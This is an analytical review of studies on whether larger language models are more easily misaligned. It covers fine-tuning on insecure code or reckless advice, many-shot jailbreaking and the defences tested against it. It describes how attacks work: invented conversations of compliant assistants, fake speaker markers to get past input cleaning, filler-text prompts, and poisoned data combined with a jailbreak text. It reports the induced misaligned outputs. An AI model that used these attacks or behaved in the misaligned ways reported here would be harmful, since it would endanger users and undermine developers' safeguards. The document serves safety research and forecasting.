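| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* | 3.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (base) | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* | 1.82 |
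| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o | 200 (estimate) | – | – | 2.38* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (base) | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* | 1.53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37* | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-30B (base) | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-30B | 30 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −1.46 | −0.48 | −0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
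| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8 | 0.07 | – | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o showed the original effect, but more weakly. On the eight original questions, 7.5% of its answers were misaligned after insecure-code training, compared with 0.2% after secure-code training. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a significant effect with both seeds. Three more showed it with one seed.

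Across all 13 models, the severity of emergent misalignment tended to rise with size. Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of r = 0.67 (p = 0.012), where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. They suggest that emergent misalignment may appear consistently only above a threshold of 200 billion parameters.

This correlation depends on the four largest models. The averages in the table give r = 0.79 for the full set, somewhat higher than the published figure, and the paper does not explain the difference. For the nine models with 120 billion parameters or fewer, r is only 0.32, which chance could easily produce. Schreiber and Goldstein worry that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o might account for the result. Leaving out just those two still gives 0.68, so the correlation does not depend on them alone, though it does need some of the largest models.

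The sizes of those models are also open to question. The figure of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o is an outside estimate. DeepSeek-V3.1 and the largest Qwen3 are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, but Schreiber and Goldstein count all of them. Counting only the parameters used for each token would make DeepSeek-V3.1, at about 37 billion, smaller than either of the 70-billion Llama models, and the correlation would be much weaker. Nobody knows which count matters more for emergent misalignment.

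The evidence for a threshold at 200 billion parameters is weaker than the evidence for the correlation. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 is as large as any model in the study, yet it showed a significant effect with only one seed. The sample also includes no open model between 120 and 235 billion parameters, so even if a threshold exists, its position is uncertain.

Comparisons within a model family support the forecast more. Among the finished Qwen3 models, the average gap grew from 0.00 at 4 billion parameters to 0.27 at 30 billion and 1.12 at 235 billion. In the base versions of Llama 3.1, it grew from 0.07 to 1.53. GPT-OSS-20B, which moved furthest in the opposite direction, was less affected than the larger GPT-OSS model, although neither result was significant. The gap fell only from Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.3-70B, which are different versions of Llama. There are only a few of these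 pairs, but they avoid comparing one company's small model with another's large one.

Models of the same size could differ greatly. The post-trained DeepSeek-V3.1 was affected twice as badly as its base version, while among the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the base version was affected and the post-trained one was not. Post-training can evidently raise or lower a model's susceptibility to emergent misalignment by as much as a large change in size.

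### Medical advice, and models that start out better aligned

Schreiber and Goldstein also trained the 12 open models on reckless medical advice. Every model became misaligned on the 240 sentences, including the one with 4 billion parameters, so the supposed threshold does not apply to this kind of data. The correlation with size was stronger, at r = 0.90 (p < 0.001).

That is the strongest correlation with size in any of these studies, but it is harder to interpret than the coding result. Some of the test sentences, such as those on human safety and welfare, are close in subject to reckless medical advice. A larger model that had only learned to give such advice more thoroughly would score worse on them, even if the misbehaviour had not spread to other subjects. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the correlation was 0.72 (p = 0.009). This is better evidence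 of spreading, although only 7 of the 12 models became significantly less truthful. Both experiments also used the same 12 models, so if some other feature of the biggest DeepSeek and Qwen models makes them easier to misalign, it could produce the trend in both.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer a reason why medical data affects more models than code does. They measured how close each of 822 test prompts lay to the training examples in a model's internal representation before fine-tuning. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The format of the data also mattered. When they rewrote advice as code without changing what it said, or turned insecure code into advice, the code versions produced much less misalignment, with an average drop of 52.5%.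 Medical advice, unlike a coding exercise, already looks like an ordinary conversation.

The size trend was stronger with medical advice than with code. If the trend arose because larger models are better at generalizing from code to conversation, it should have been weaker with medical advice, which is already closer to conversation. Either larger models learn the fine-tuned behavior itself more thoroughly, or the overlap between the medical data and the test inflates the correlation.

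Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models with higher alignment scores before fine-tuning lost more of their alignment during insecure-code training (r = −0.60, p = 0.002), and controlling for size made almost no difference. But initial alignment did not predict the difference in alignment between insecure-code and secure-code training (r = −0.15, p = 0.50). They conclude that well-aligned models may lose more alignment from fine-tuning of any kind, with insecure code adding about the same harm to each model. Part of the correlation may also arise because a model that starts near the top of a ten-point scale has more points to lose.

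### Eight models and thirteen datasets

Domingues and colleagues, who found no clear relation with size, tested fewer and smaller models than Schreiber and Goldstein but used many more kinds of training data. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has thirteen datasets, including insecure code, wrong advice about cars, careers and law, and examples of flattery and fabrication. They tested each model on 3,202 prompts covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and help with weapons, and removed prompts on any subject that the training data had covered. Across all models, susceptibility averaged 0.233 for the harmful datasets and −0.023 for the matched harmless ones.

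They describe how susceptibility relates to model size only in words, but their scores are enough to calculate a rank correlation, which compares the models' order by size with their order by susceptibility. Here $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Susceptibility | Size rank | Susceptibility rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 0.217 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
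| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 0.236 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 | 0.220 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 | 0.565 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 0.001 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 | 0.079 | 6 | 2 | 16 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 0.197 | 7 | 3 | 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 0.306 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 94. For $n$ models the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 94}{8 \times 63} \approx -0.12$$

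A value this close to zero means that model size barely predicted susceptibility in this sample. With only eight models, this is weak evidence that size has no effect in general. A rough 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to +0.6, which leaves room for a fairly strong trend in either direction.

Comparisons within a model generation are more informative. Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B had almost identical scores, and Qwen3-32B scored slightly lower than Qwen3-8B. Neither pair shows the increase the forecast would predict, though the models in each pair differ in size only threefold or fourfold, much less than the smallest and largest models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study.

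Each model had only one training run per dataset, so the published confidence intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for chance variation in training, which can be large. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, changing the seed doubled the gap for Llama-3.1-70B and reversed its sign for Llama-3.3-70B. Averaging over thirteen datasets should reduce this noise, but a difference as small as the one between the two Qwen3 models could still be due to chance.

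The highest score is also doubtful because Ministral-3-14B, the model that produced it, lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. It also scored 0.275 after training on secure code, while no other harmless dataset raised any model's score above 0.090.

Qwen3.8-27B, which had the lowest score, hardly changed whatever the dataset. Domingues and colleagues checked that the training had converged and that the added matrices were active during the tests. They suggest that the model's hybrid architecture may be responsible. In an ordinary language model, every layer has an attention component, which combines information from different tokens, and a second component that processes each token separately. Only 16 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers use full attention. The other 48 combine tokens through a state-space mechanism, which the researchers'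 LoRA set-up left unchanged, although it did alter the second component in all 64 layers. The near-zero score may therefore show that this form of fine-tuning has little effect on the model, and retraining all the weights might give a very different result.

Architecture may not fully explain the differences between models. Two of the thirteen datasets taught behaviours that the benchmark also measures, fabricating facts and flattering the user, so the researchers could check whether each model had learned the behaviour it was trained on. Qwen3.8-27B had learned neither. Gemma-4-31B had barely learned them, with shifts of 0.010 and 0.053, while the other six models shifted by at least 0.479 for fabrication and 0.224 for flattery. The check is rough because it used few prompts and only subjects absent from the training data. Still, a model that has not learned the narrow behaviour has little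 to generalise, so it would be premature to credit the low scores of these two models, the newest tested, to better safety training.

Leaving out Qwen3.8-27B changes the rank correlation from −0.12 to exactly zero, and leaving out Gemma-4-31B as well changes it to +0.26. With six models, that is still far from significant, but the sign of the trend depends on whether the comparison includes these two models, which hardly responded to the training.

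### How much each model has learned

Models can differ in how much they learn from the same amount of data, which affects every comparison by size. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 models on several narrow datasets. In most cases, misalignment on other questions rose as training loss fell. None of the several learning-rate schedules they tried gave clearly better alignment at the same or a lower loss.

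Work on sample efficiency suggests that larger models reach a lower loss on the same examples. If so, they will tend to become more misaligned even if they are no more prone to generalise from bad data. The learning rate also matters a great deal, and a much lower one removed about three quarters of the effect in GPT-4o. Domingues and colleagues gave every model the same learning rate, which may have been too low for some. Schreiber and Goldstein chose a rate for each model using a scaling rule of thumb, so a poor choice for the smallest or largest models could create or hide a trend.

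Comparing models at equal training loss would show whether larger ones generalise more from the same amount of learning. But the forecast covers misalignment from either faster learning or wider generalisation, since a customer who fine-tunes a large model on bad data has little reason to care which one caused it.

### Which results conflict

Three further studies, all from 2025, compared smaller models. Craig Dickson's *The Devil in the Details* tested models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein report that larger models in that study were less misaligned (r = −0.63), but that the result was not significant (p = 0.07) and misalignment was rare at every size. They also report that in *Thought Crime*, a study of reasoning models by James Chua and colleagues, bad medical data made Qwen3-32B give misaligned answers about 42% of the time, against 0% to 9% for Qwen3-8B. *Model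 Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Edward Turner and colleagues, tested models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. According to Betley and colleagues, it found more misalignment in larger models in every family except Gemma.

| Study | Parameters | Harmful training data | Change with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 4B–671B | Insecure code | Rises, mainly above 200B |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 4B–671B | Medical advice | Rises strongly |
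| Domingues and colleagues | 4B–70B | Thirteen datasets | No clear trend |
| Dickson | 1B–32B | Insecure code | Falls, not significant |
| Turner and colleagues | 0.5B–32B | Medical, financial and sports advice | Rises, except in Gemma |
| Chua and colleagues | 8B and 32B | Medical advice | Rises |

Differences in the model sizes tested account for much of the disagreement over insecure code. Dickson tested only small models, and Schreiber and Goldstein also found little effect at those sizes. Chua and colleagues found no effect when they trained Qwen3-32B on insecure code. In EMERGE, insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight original questions across eight models of up to 70 billion parameters. A sample in which almost no model is affected cannot show much of a trend with size.

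Measured misalignment also depends heavily on the test. The same models that scored zero on the eight questions became noticeably more discriminatory after insecure-code training, with a shift of 0.18. Betley and colleagues found that asking for answers as Python code raised the misalignment rate in all their insecure-code models, including some that had seemed unaffected. Small models may therefore be less immune than their scores on the standard questions suggest.

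The results for Qwen3 conflict. Chua and colleagues found far more misalignment in the 32-billion model than in the 8-billion one, while Domingues and colleagues found slightly less. Both compared the same sizes, so a difference in size range cannot explain the conflict, but a difference in data could. The published medical dataset from Chua and colleagues has about 33,000 examples, while Domingues and colleagues averaged over thirteen datasets, and their medical one has about 10,000. Domingues and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Fine-tuning made Qwen3-8B much less coherent, too, and the benchmark discards incoherent answers, so the smaller model's score is based on a more selective set of answers. Running both models on both medical datasets with several seeds would do much to settle the question, and would take little compute at these sizes.

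Turner and colleagues' rising trend also fits poorly with the flat or falling pairs in EMERGE. Their exception for Gemma resembles the reversed trend that Bowen and colleagues found in Gemma 2. Two studies have now found that a Gemma series departs from the pattern in most other families, which makes a single size trend for all developers' models less plausible.

The proposed threshold of 200 billion parameters also conflicts with the original research. Betley and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with insecure code in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which is less than a sixth of that size and which Schreiber and Goldstein did not test. According to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, insecure code has this effect within the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families only in versions specialised for coding. Schreiber and Goldstein's second run of the Llama 3.1 base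 model is an exception, but specialisation clearly matters. Perhaps a model has to understand code well enough to recognise the security hole before it can learn anything general from it. Large general-purpose models usually would, and so would a small model with enough training in code. If so, the effect of insecure code could grow from one generation to the next even if the models stayed the same size, because developers keep making them better at programming.

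## Experiments with long prompts

Many-shot prompting, unlike poisoning and fine-tuning, works without influencing a model's training. If newer models respond more strongly to examples in a prompt, anyone with an ordinary chat account could exploit this, and guarding the training data would not help.

### How examples work without training

A prompt affects a model's output by changing its activations, the numbers the model computes from the text. Because of attention, these depend on everything earlier in the prompt, so the answer to a question can change with the text before it. For example, a model given a list of English words with their French translations will usually translate the next English word without being asked. Researchers call this in-context learning. A many-shot attack uses it to counteract safety training. The prompt contains an invented conversation in which an assistant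 complies with one harmful request after another, followed by the request the attacker wants answered.

The context window limits how many examples fit in a prompt. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) tested up to 48 examples in prompts of at most 8,192 tokens. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) fitted 512 examples into about 128,000 tokens, and a window of a million tokens would hold about 4,000 of the same length. A new model with a larger window can therefore be more exposed than its predecessor, even if each example affects both models equally.

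### The power law of 2024

The forecast for prompts goes back to *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), in which Cem Anil, Esin Durmus and colleagues gave the most widely used closed models of the time up to hundreds of examples of undesirable behaviour. They tracked the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a harmful answer, which is $-\ln p$ when the model gives that answer probability $p$. An NLL of 0 means certainty, and higher values mean the answer is less likely. As the number of examples grew, the NLL fell along a power law:

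$$\text{NLL}(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $C$ sets the starting level, the exponent $\alpha$ determines how fast the curve falls, and $K$ is the curve's lower limit. When $K$ is zero, the curve is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$ on logarithmic axes. Larger models tended to need fewer examples to reach the same likelihood.

Solving for the number of examples that brings the NLL down to a target $L$ gives

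$$n = \left(\frac{C}{L-K}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The table applies this to invented values, with $K = 0$ and a target of 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61%.

| | $C$ | $\alpha$ | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 2 | 0.25 | $4^4 = 256$ |
| Large model | 2 | 0.5 | $4^2 = 16$ |
| Large model, higher starting level | 4 | 0.5 | $8^2 = 64$ |
| Large model, flatter slope | 2 | 0.2 | $4^5 = 1{,}024$ |

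Doubling the exponent cuts the number of examples needed from 256 to 16. The last two rows show two ways a defence could help the large model. Raising the starting level multiplies the number needed by a fixed factor, here four. This only delays the forecast outcome, because a context window four times as long has room for the extra examples. Flattening the slope raises the number needed to a power, and with a slope of zero no number of examples is enough, so this kind of defence could make the forecast wrong.

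### What ordinary safety training changes

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer an account of why safety training might affect only the starting level. They treat the model as if it were weighing several descriptions of the text it is reading, such as "a safe assistant" and "a harmful assistant". Each example shifts the balance. With two descriptions, the simplest version is

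$$\text{odds after } n \text{ examples} = \text{odds before} \times r^n$$

where $r$ is how many times likelier each example is under the harmful description than under the safe one. Suppose $r = 2$ and the odds of the harmful description start at 1 to 100. Seven examples then make it the likelier one. If safety training cuts the odds to 1 to a million, the attacker needs 20. A ten-thousandfold reduction has cost the attacker 13 more examples.

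Arora and colleagues fitted their law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. They found that tuning lowered the initial odds of harmful behaviour, but the model still picked it up from enough examples. In toy models of up to 114 million parameters, trained on artificial data, larger models needed more post-training to suppress an unwanted behaviour. That fits the explanation that models get too little safety training, but the toy models are very different from the models people use.

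The same study gives a reason not to trust the power law far beyond the data. Arora and colleagues fitted it and three rival curves to results from seven tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The average errors ranged only from 0.160 to 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Curves that nearly match over the first few hundred examples can still give very different predictions for the next few thousand. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes an S-shaped curve, in which behaviour changes suddenly once enough examples accumulate. A model that follows such a curve could pass a test with 50 examples and then, with little warning, fail with 100.

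### Defences that change the slope

Anil and colleagues found that fine-tuning against the attack raised the starting level but did not change the slope. Ackerman and Panickssery (the latter also worked on the 2024 study) got a different result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in a proper refusal. They also tested input cleaning, in which the company running the model strips out the markers that show whether the user or the assistant is speaking. An attacker can replace these with invented markers, so the tests and the training data included invented markers too.

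The table gives the slope of the fitted line for four sets of attacks. A negative slope means more examples make the bad answer more likely.

| Attack | Cleaning only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Insulting the user | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

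Fine-tuning flattened the slope in every set and removed the downward trend in three. After 48 examples of insults, the original model gave acceptable answers 3% or 4% of the time, depending on which of two AI judges graded them, while the fine-tuned model did so at least 97% of the time. Cleaning alone worked almost perfectly against the harmful questions but left the slope for insults unchanged, and the model still gave unacceptable answers to more than half of the insult prompts.

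Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the 2024 result to the invented markers in their training data. Without those markers, the fine-tuning did not generalise. They also suspect that cleaning worked partly because an 8-billion-parameter model is bad at reading unfamiliar markers. A larger model might read them correctly, so this defence could weaken as models improve.

The fine-tuned model learned a harmless number task from examples as well as the original did. This suggests that fine-tuning can suppress learning from bad examples without harming useful learning, at least within prompts and for this one small model. However, the judges preferred the style of the original model's replies in ordinary conversation.

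The remaining slope in set 1 means that a longer prompt could still make the attack work. Ackerman and Panickssery project that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail on those questions at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which they describe as four times the model's context window. But Kim and colleagues ran the same model with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so if the trend continues, an attack long enough to work would fit in the prompt.

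### One refusal at the end of the prompt

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that takes less compute and works without changing the model's weights. They added one fixed example, a harmful request followed by a refusal, after the user's last question. They then measured the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get a harmful answer, with 32 to 256 examples in the attack prompt.

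| Model | Without the added refusal | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Peak of 63.5% | Below 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rises from 22.0% to 39.5% | Below 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Rises to 10.7% | Below 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Rises to 12.1% | Below 2.5% |

In a separate comparison, the added refusal cut the success rate from 10.2% to 4.5% for GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper gives inconsistent example counts for some of its figures. Llama's 63.5% appears once for 32 examples and once for 64, so the exact shape of the undefended curves is uncertain.

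With the defence in place, success stayed low up to 256 examples. The slope may now be close to zero, or the defence may have raised the starting level so far that 256 examples are not enough to overcome it, in which case a longer prompt might still succeed. Success rates cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because a model can refuse every time while the harmful answer steadily becomes more likely. Measuring the NLL with the refusal in place would show which is correct for the open models.

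Attacks on Llama succeeded 58.0% of the time when the refusal came at the start of the prompt, 42.5% when it came in the middle and 4.2% when it came at the end. A simple Bayesian account, in which every example counts equally, cannot explain why one refusal outweighs dozens of harmful examples only when it comes last. Chen and colleagues instead compare the examples to small steps of harmful fine-tuning, which the refusal reverses. They show that a model's activations drift steadily as examples accumulate, but their argument that this amounts to fine-tuning rests on an approximation. It is not yet a good reason to expect the same trend with model size in prompts as in training.

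The defence also requires the defender to control the end of the prompt. A company that runs its own model has that control, but a person who has downloaded the weights can leave the refusal out.

The undefended results don't fit a simple forecast either. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, was much harder to attack than the two small models. These models come from different companies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size, but DeepSeek-V3's greater size clearly did not make it an easy target. A low success rate here also doesn't mean that a model resists prompt-based attacks in general. An attack called X-teaming, in which other AI models adapt their messages over several turns, succeeded against undefended GPT-4o 89.3% of the time on the same set of requests.

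### Whether the examples matter at all

Kim and colleagues question whether many-shot attacks work through learning from examples. They tested eight Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using 50 clearly harmful questions. They varied the number of examples at each prompt length and found that the attacks' success depended mostly on the length. Harmless examples worked about as well as harmful ones, and better in the Llama models, and even meaningless filler text could be enough for an attack to succeed.

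Most of these experiments also began with an instruction meant to override the model's safety training. With an ordinary instruction to be helpful, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to its maximum length. The results therefore mainly show that long prompts make another attack more effective, which differs from the 2024 study's claim.

The success rate also did not rise steadily with prompt length. It tended to peak at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fall, and then rise again near the maximum length, a pattern that a power law cannot fit. In Llama-3.1-8B, the NLL of harmful answers fell steadily while the success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range. Kim and colleagues point out that NLL tends to fall in longer contexts anyway, so part of the power law may reflect text becoming more predictable in general.

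The near-zero rate is striking because the other teams attacked the same model successfully. Ackerman and Panickssery got unacceptable answers to about 45% of the questions in set 1, and Chen and colleagues reached 63.5%. The teams used different questions, examples and judges, so comparing an old model's score from one paper with a new model's score from another could produce a false trend across model generations.

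Instruction tuning seems to have changed which prompts work best. Before tuning, Llama-3.1-8B was more vulnerable to harmful examples than to harmless ones, as expected under the learning account. After tuning, it was more vulnerable to harmless ones. Developers may have trained the model against the known attack but left it vulnerable to other kinds of long context.

Larger Llama models were more vulnerable to filler text than smaller ones, which supports the forecast. But filler contains no bad behaviour to learn, so faster learning cannot explain the difference. If models lose track of their safety training because they handle long texts poorly, later generations that handle them better might be less vulnerable. Kim and colleagues did not establish why filler has this effect. They also tested no defence, so their results give no slope to compare with the others.

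### Behaviour to continue, or information to read

Emergent misalignment can also arise from a prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, then asked it 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. They presented the advice, in the same words, either as a series of answers by an assistant, with a space for the next answer, or as excerpts from documents to consult.

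They repeated this with ten separate sets of advice on each subject. With the financial advice, 30.6% of answers were misaligned when the prompt presented the advice as behaviour to continue, and 0.6% when it presented the advice as documents. With the sports advice, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%. The gap was nearly as wide on 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime, so the model was doing more than repeating the advice.

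Further tests showed that the invitation to continue was essential. When Liu and colleagues told the model to carry on in the style of the documents, the misalignment rate for one set of financial advice rose from 0% to 68.0%. With safe advice and the same instruction, it stayed at 0%. The dose in a prompt therefore depends on both the number of examples and how the prompt presents them. Developers can use presentation to reduce misalignment. In tests on the same model, a system message (an instruction from whoever runs the service, which takes priority over the user's) that labelled the text as untrusted evidence cut misalignment rates from 40–56% to zero. Liu and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get round that message.

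In a smaller test with a single set of financial advice, the misalignment rate fell from about 40% with two to eight examples to 7.8% with 64, as the model refused more often. Because the test used only one set, the decline could be due to the particular examples added. The power law describes how likely a model is to repeat the behaviour in its examples, and there is no reason to assume that the spread of misbehaviour to other subjects follows the same curve.

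The appendix identifies the other models and gives their results.

| Model | Content of examples | Misaligned, as behaviour | Misaligned, as documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Financial advice | 30.6% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sports advice | 32.3% | 0.8% |
| Grok 4.1 | Financial advice | 10.9% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | False beliefs | 12.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Financial advice | 1.6% | 0.8% |
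| Kimi K2.5 | False beliefs | 6.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Both | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Both | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 | Both | 0% | 0% |

The zeros come from a short test with only 32 answers in each condition. Even if those answers were independent, a true rate of up to about 9% could have produced a zero. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 may therefore have a small weakness like Kimi's, but almost certainly not one as large as Gemini's.

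Liu and colleagues also tested open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families, using up to 128 examples. None showed a clear gap. Most refused or became incoherent, and within Qwen2.5 the rates were too close to zero at every size to show a trend.

Models available at about the same time ranged from no measured effect to roughly three misaligned answers in ten, which contradicts the claim that frontier models in general are easy to misalign with a few examples. Unlike the comparison of four Gemma generations, the study tested no earlier versions of the closed models, so we can't tell from it whether Gemini became more susceptible or the others became less so. Forecasts for this kind of attack would have to be made for each developer, because the differences between companies are much larger than any trend with model size detected in these experiments.

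## Extending the measured trends to larger models

Most of the experiments on training data used models with at most 72 billion parameters. Frontier models may be many times larger, so a forecast about them extrapolates well beyond the measured sizes. This extrapolation depends on assumptions that experiments on small models cannot test.

### From 72 billion to one trillion parameters

The most useful line comes from Bowen and colleagues, whose regression pools eight series of open models. For answers to dangerous requests, their estimated effect of size was 0.063, on a scale from 0 to 1. Extending the line from 72 billion parameters, their largest size, to one trillion gives an increase of

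$$0.063 \times \ln\frac{1000}{72} \approx 0.063 \times 2.63 \approx 0.17$$

This again assumes a natural logarithm. Bowen and colleagues do not state the base, and with base 10 the increase would be only 0.07.

The standard error of 0.020 puts the slope between about 0.024 and 0.102, and the increase between 0.06 and 0.27. Both ranges assume that the trend stays linear and that a new model's series follows the same trend. Gemma 2's corrected slope was −0.063, so the same calculation for a trillion-parameter Gemma 2 gives a decrease of 0.17. A second correction method gives a slope of −0.122, which would mean a decrease of 0.32.

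### Three curves that agree on small models

A straight line is only one way to extend the trend. The table compares it with two other curves. All three use invented values and start from a susceptibility of 0.40 at 72 billion parameters. With $N$ in billions, the line is $0.40 + 0.063\ln(N/72)$. The curve that levels off is $0.445 - 0.383/\sqrt{N}$. The other curve follows the line up to 200 billion parameters, where Schreiber and Goldstein suggest a threshold for emergent misalignment, and then jumps by 0.30.

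| Parameters | Straight line | Levels off | Jumps at 200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 12 billion | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 72 billion | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 trillion | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.87 |

The curves differ by at most about 0.05 up to 72 billion parameters, a gap that variation between model series could easily hide. At one trillion parameters, their predictions range from almost no further increase to near-total failure. Testing more small models would help detect the levelling off, but it could not reveal a jump at 200 billion.

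Susceptibility must eventually level off because the score cannot exceed 1, but the straight-line trend would not reach that limit until about a quadrillion parameters. An earlier plateau would need another cause, such as a dose of poison too weak to remove the remaining refusals.

Under a stronger attack, one frontier model has already come close to maximum susceptibility. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on data that was 98% harmless and 2% harmful, and added a known jailbreak text (wording that gets round a model's refusals) to the harmful examples and the test questions. Refusals of dangerous requests fell from 94% to 4%. This attack was not tried on the open models, so the result does not belong on any of the curves. But it shows that a plateau could be misleading, because once a score is near its maximum, susceptibility at that dose can hardly rise, while the dose needed to reach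 that score can keep falling.

### How much better training would have to be

A forecast about generations also has to allow for changes in training. In the equation given earlier, susceptibility is a starting level for each series plus a slope $\beta$ times the logarithm of size, so better training can offset growth by lowering the level. Here the level means the susceptibility at 10 billion parameters. If both generations have the same slope, the successor is no more susceptible than the old model when its level is lower by at least

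$$\beta \ln\frac{N_{\text{new}}}{N_{\text{old}}}$$

If the slope is 0.063, a tenfold increase in size requires the level to fall by 0.145. Given the uncertainty in the slope, the required fall could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.24. At the same slope of 0.063, a doubling in size requires a fall of 0.044.

Better training would have to lower the old generation's level by 0.145, which is more than a third if that level was 0.40. A second tenfold increase would require another fall of 0.145, to 0.11, and a third increase would require a level below zero. A developer that kept growing its models at that rate would eventually have to flatten the slope as well as lower the level.

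Slopes can also get steeper. Suppose a new generation's level is 0.15 lower at 10 billion parameters, but its slope is 0.10 instead of 0.063. This advantage shrinks with size and disappears at about 580 billion parameters. At one trillion, the new generation is slightly worse, so tests on its smaller versions would show an improvement that its largest version did not have.

### Why parameter count is a poor measure of progress

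These calculations need the sizes of both models, and the developers of most leading closed models do not publish them. Published sizes can also be ambiguous. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments on Qwen3-235B-A22B and a later model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The names give the total number of parameters and the number active for each token, in billions. The later model has 69% more parameters in total but 23% fewer active ones. With a slope of 0.063, the predicted change in susceptibility is +0.03 using total parameters and −0.02 using active parameters.

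If every model in a series trains on the same amount of text, training compute is proportional to model size, so experiments on that series cannot show which of the two drives susceptibility. The forecasts differ for a successor of the same size trained on ten times as much text. Its score should stay the same if size drives susceptibility, but rise by 0.145 if compute does, as it would for a tenfold larger model.

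Reasoning training can change a model's behaviour without adding any parameters, and a new architecture can change how much a given fine-tuning method affects it. A capability score might reflect more of these changes than a parameter count does. But a mathematics or coding score may not track how quickly a model learns from bad examples, so researchers would have to check that relation before using it for a forecast.

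### How the defender's work grows

The forecast concerns how easily others can misalign a model. A related question is how much work developers must do to align it in the first place. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, calls this work the alignment burden. It is the amount of a stated resource, such as training examples or computing, that a stated method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. For each kind of risk, Canale models the burden as a power of size:

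$$B(N) = a N^k$$

The developer's budget usually grows too. If it is proportional to $N$, safety's share of it is proportional to $N^{k-1}$, which falls as models grow when $k$ is below 1, stays level when $k$ is 1, and rises when $k$ is above 1. With $k = 0.6$, a model ten times larger needs about four times the safety work, but safety's share of the budget falls to about 40% of what it was. With $k = 1.2$, it needs about sixteen times the work, and the share rises by more than half.

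The threshold of 1 depends on how fast the budget grows with model size. If a developer increases training text in proportion to model size, training compute grows as $N^2$, and the threshold for a burden measured in compute is 2. Human reviewers' time may hardly grow, in which case its threshold would be near zero.

### Why fits on small models can be too optimistic

A total burden often combines several risks that grow at different rates. Suppose that there are two, with $k_2$ larger than $k_1$:

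$$B(N) = a_1 N^{k_1} + a_2 N^{k_2}$$

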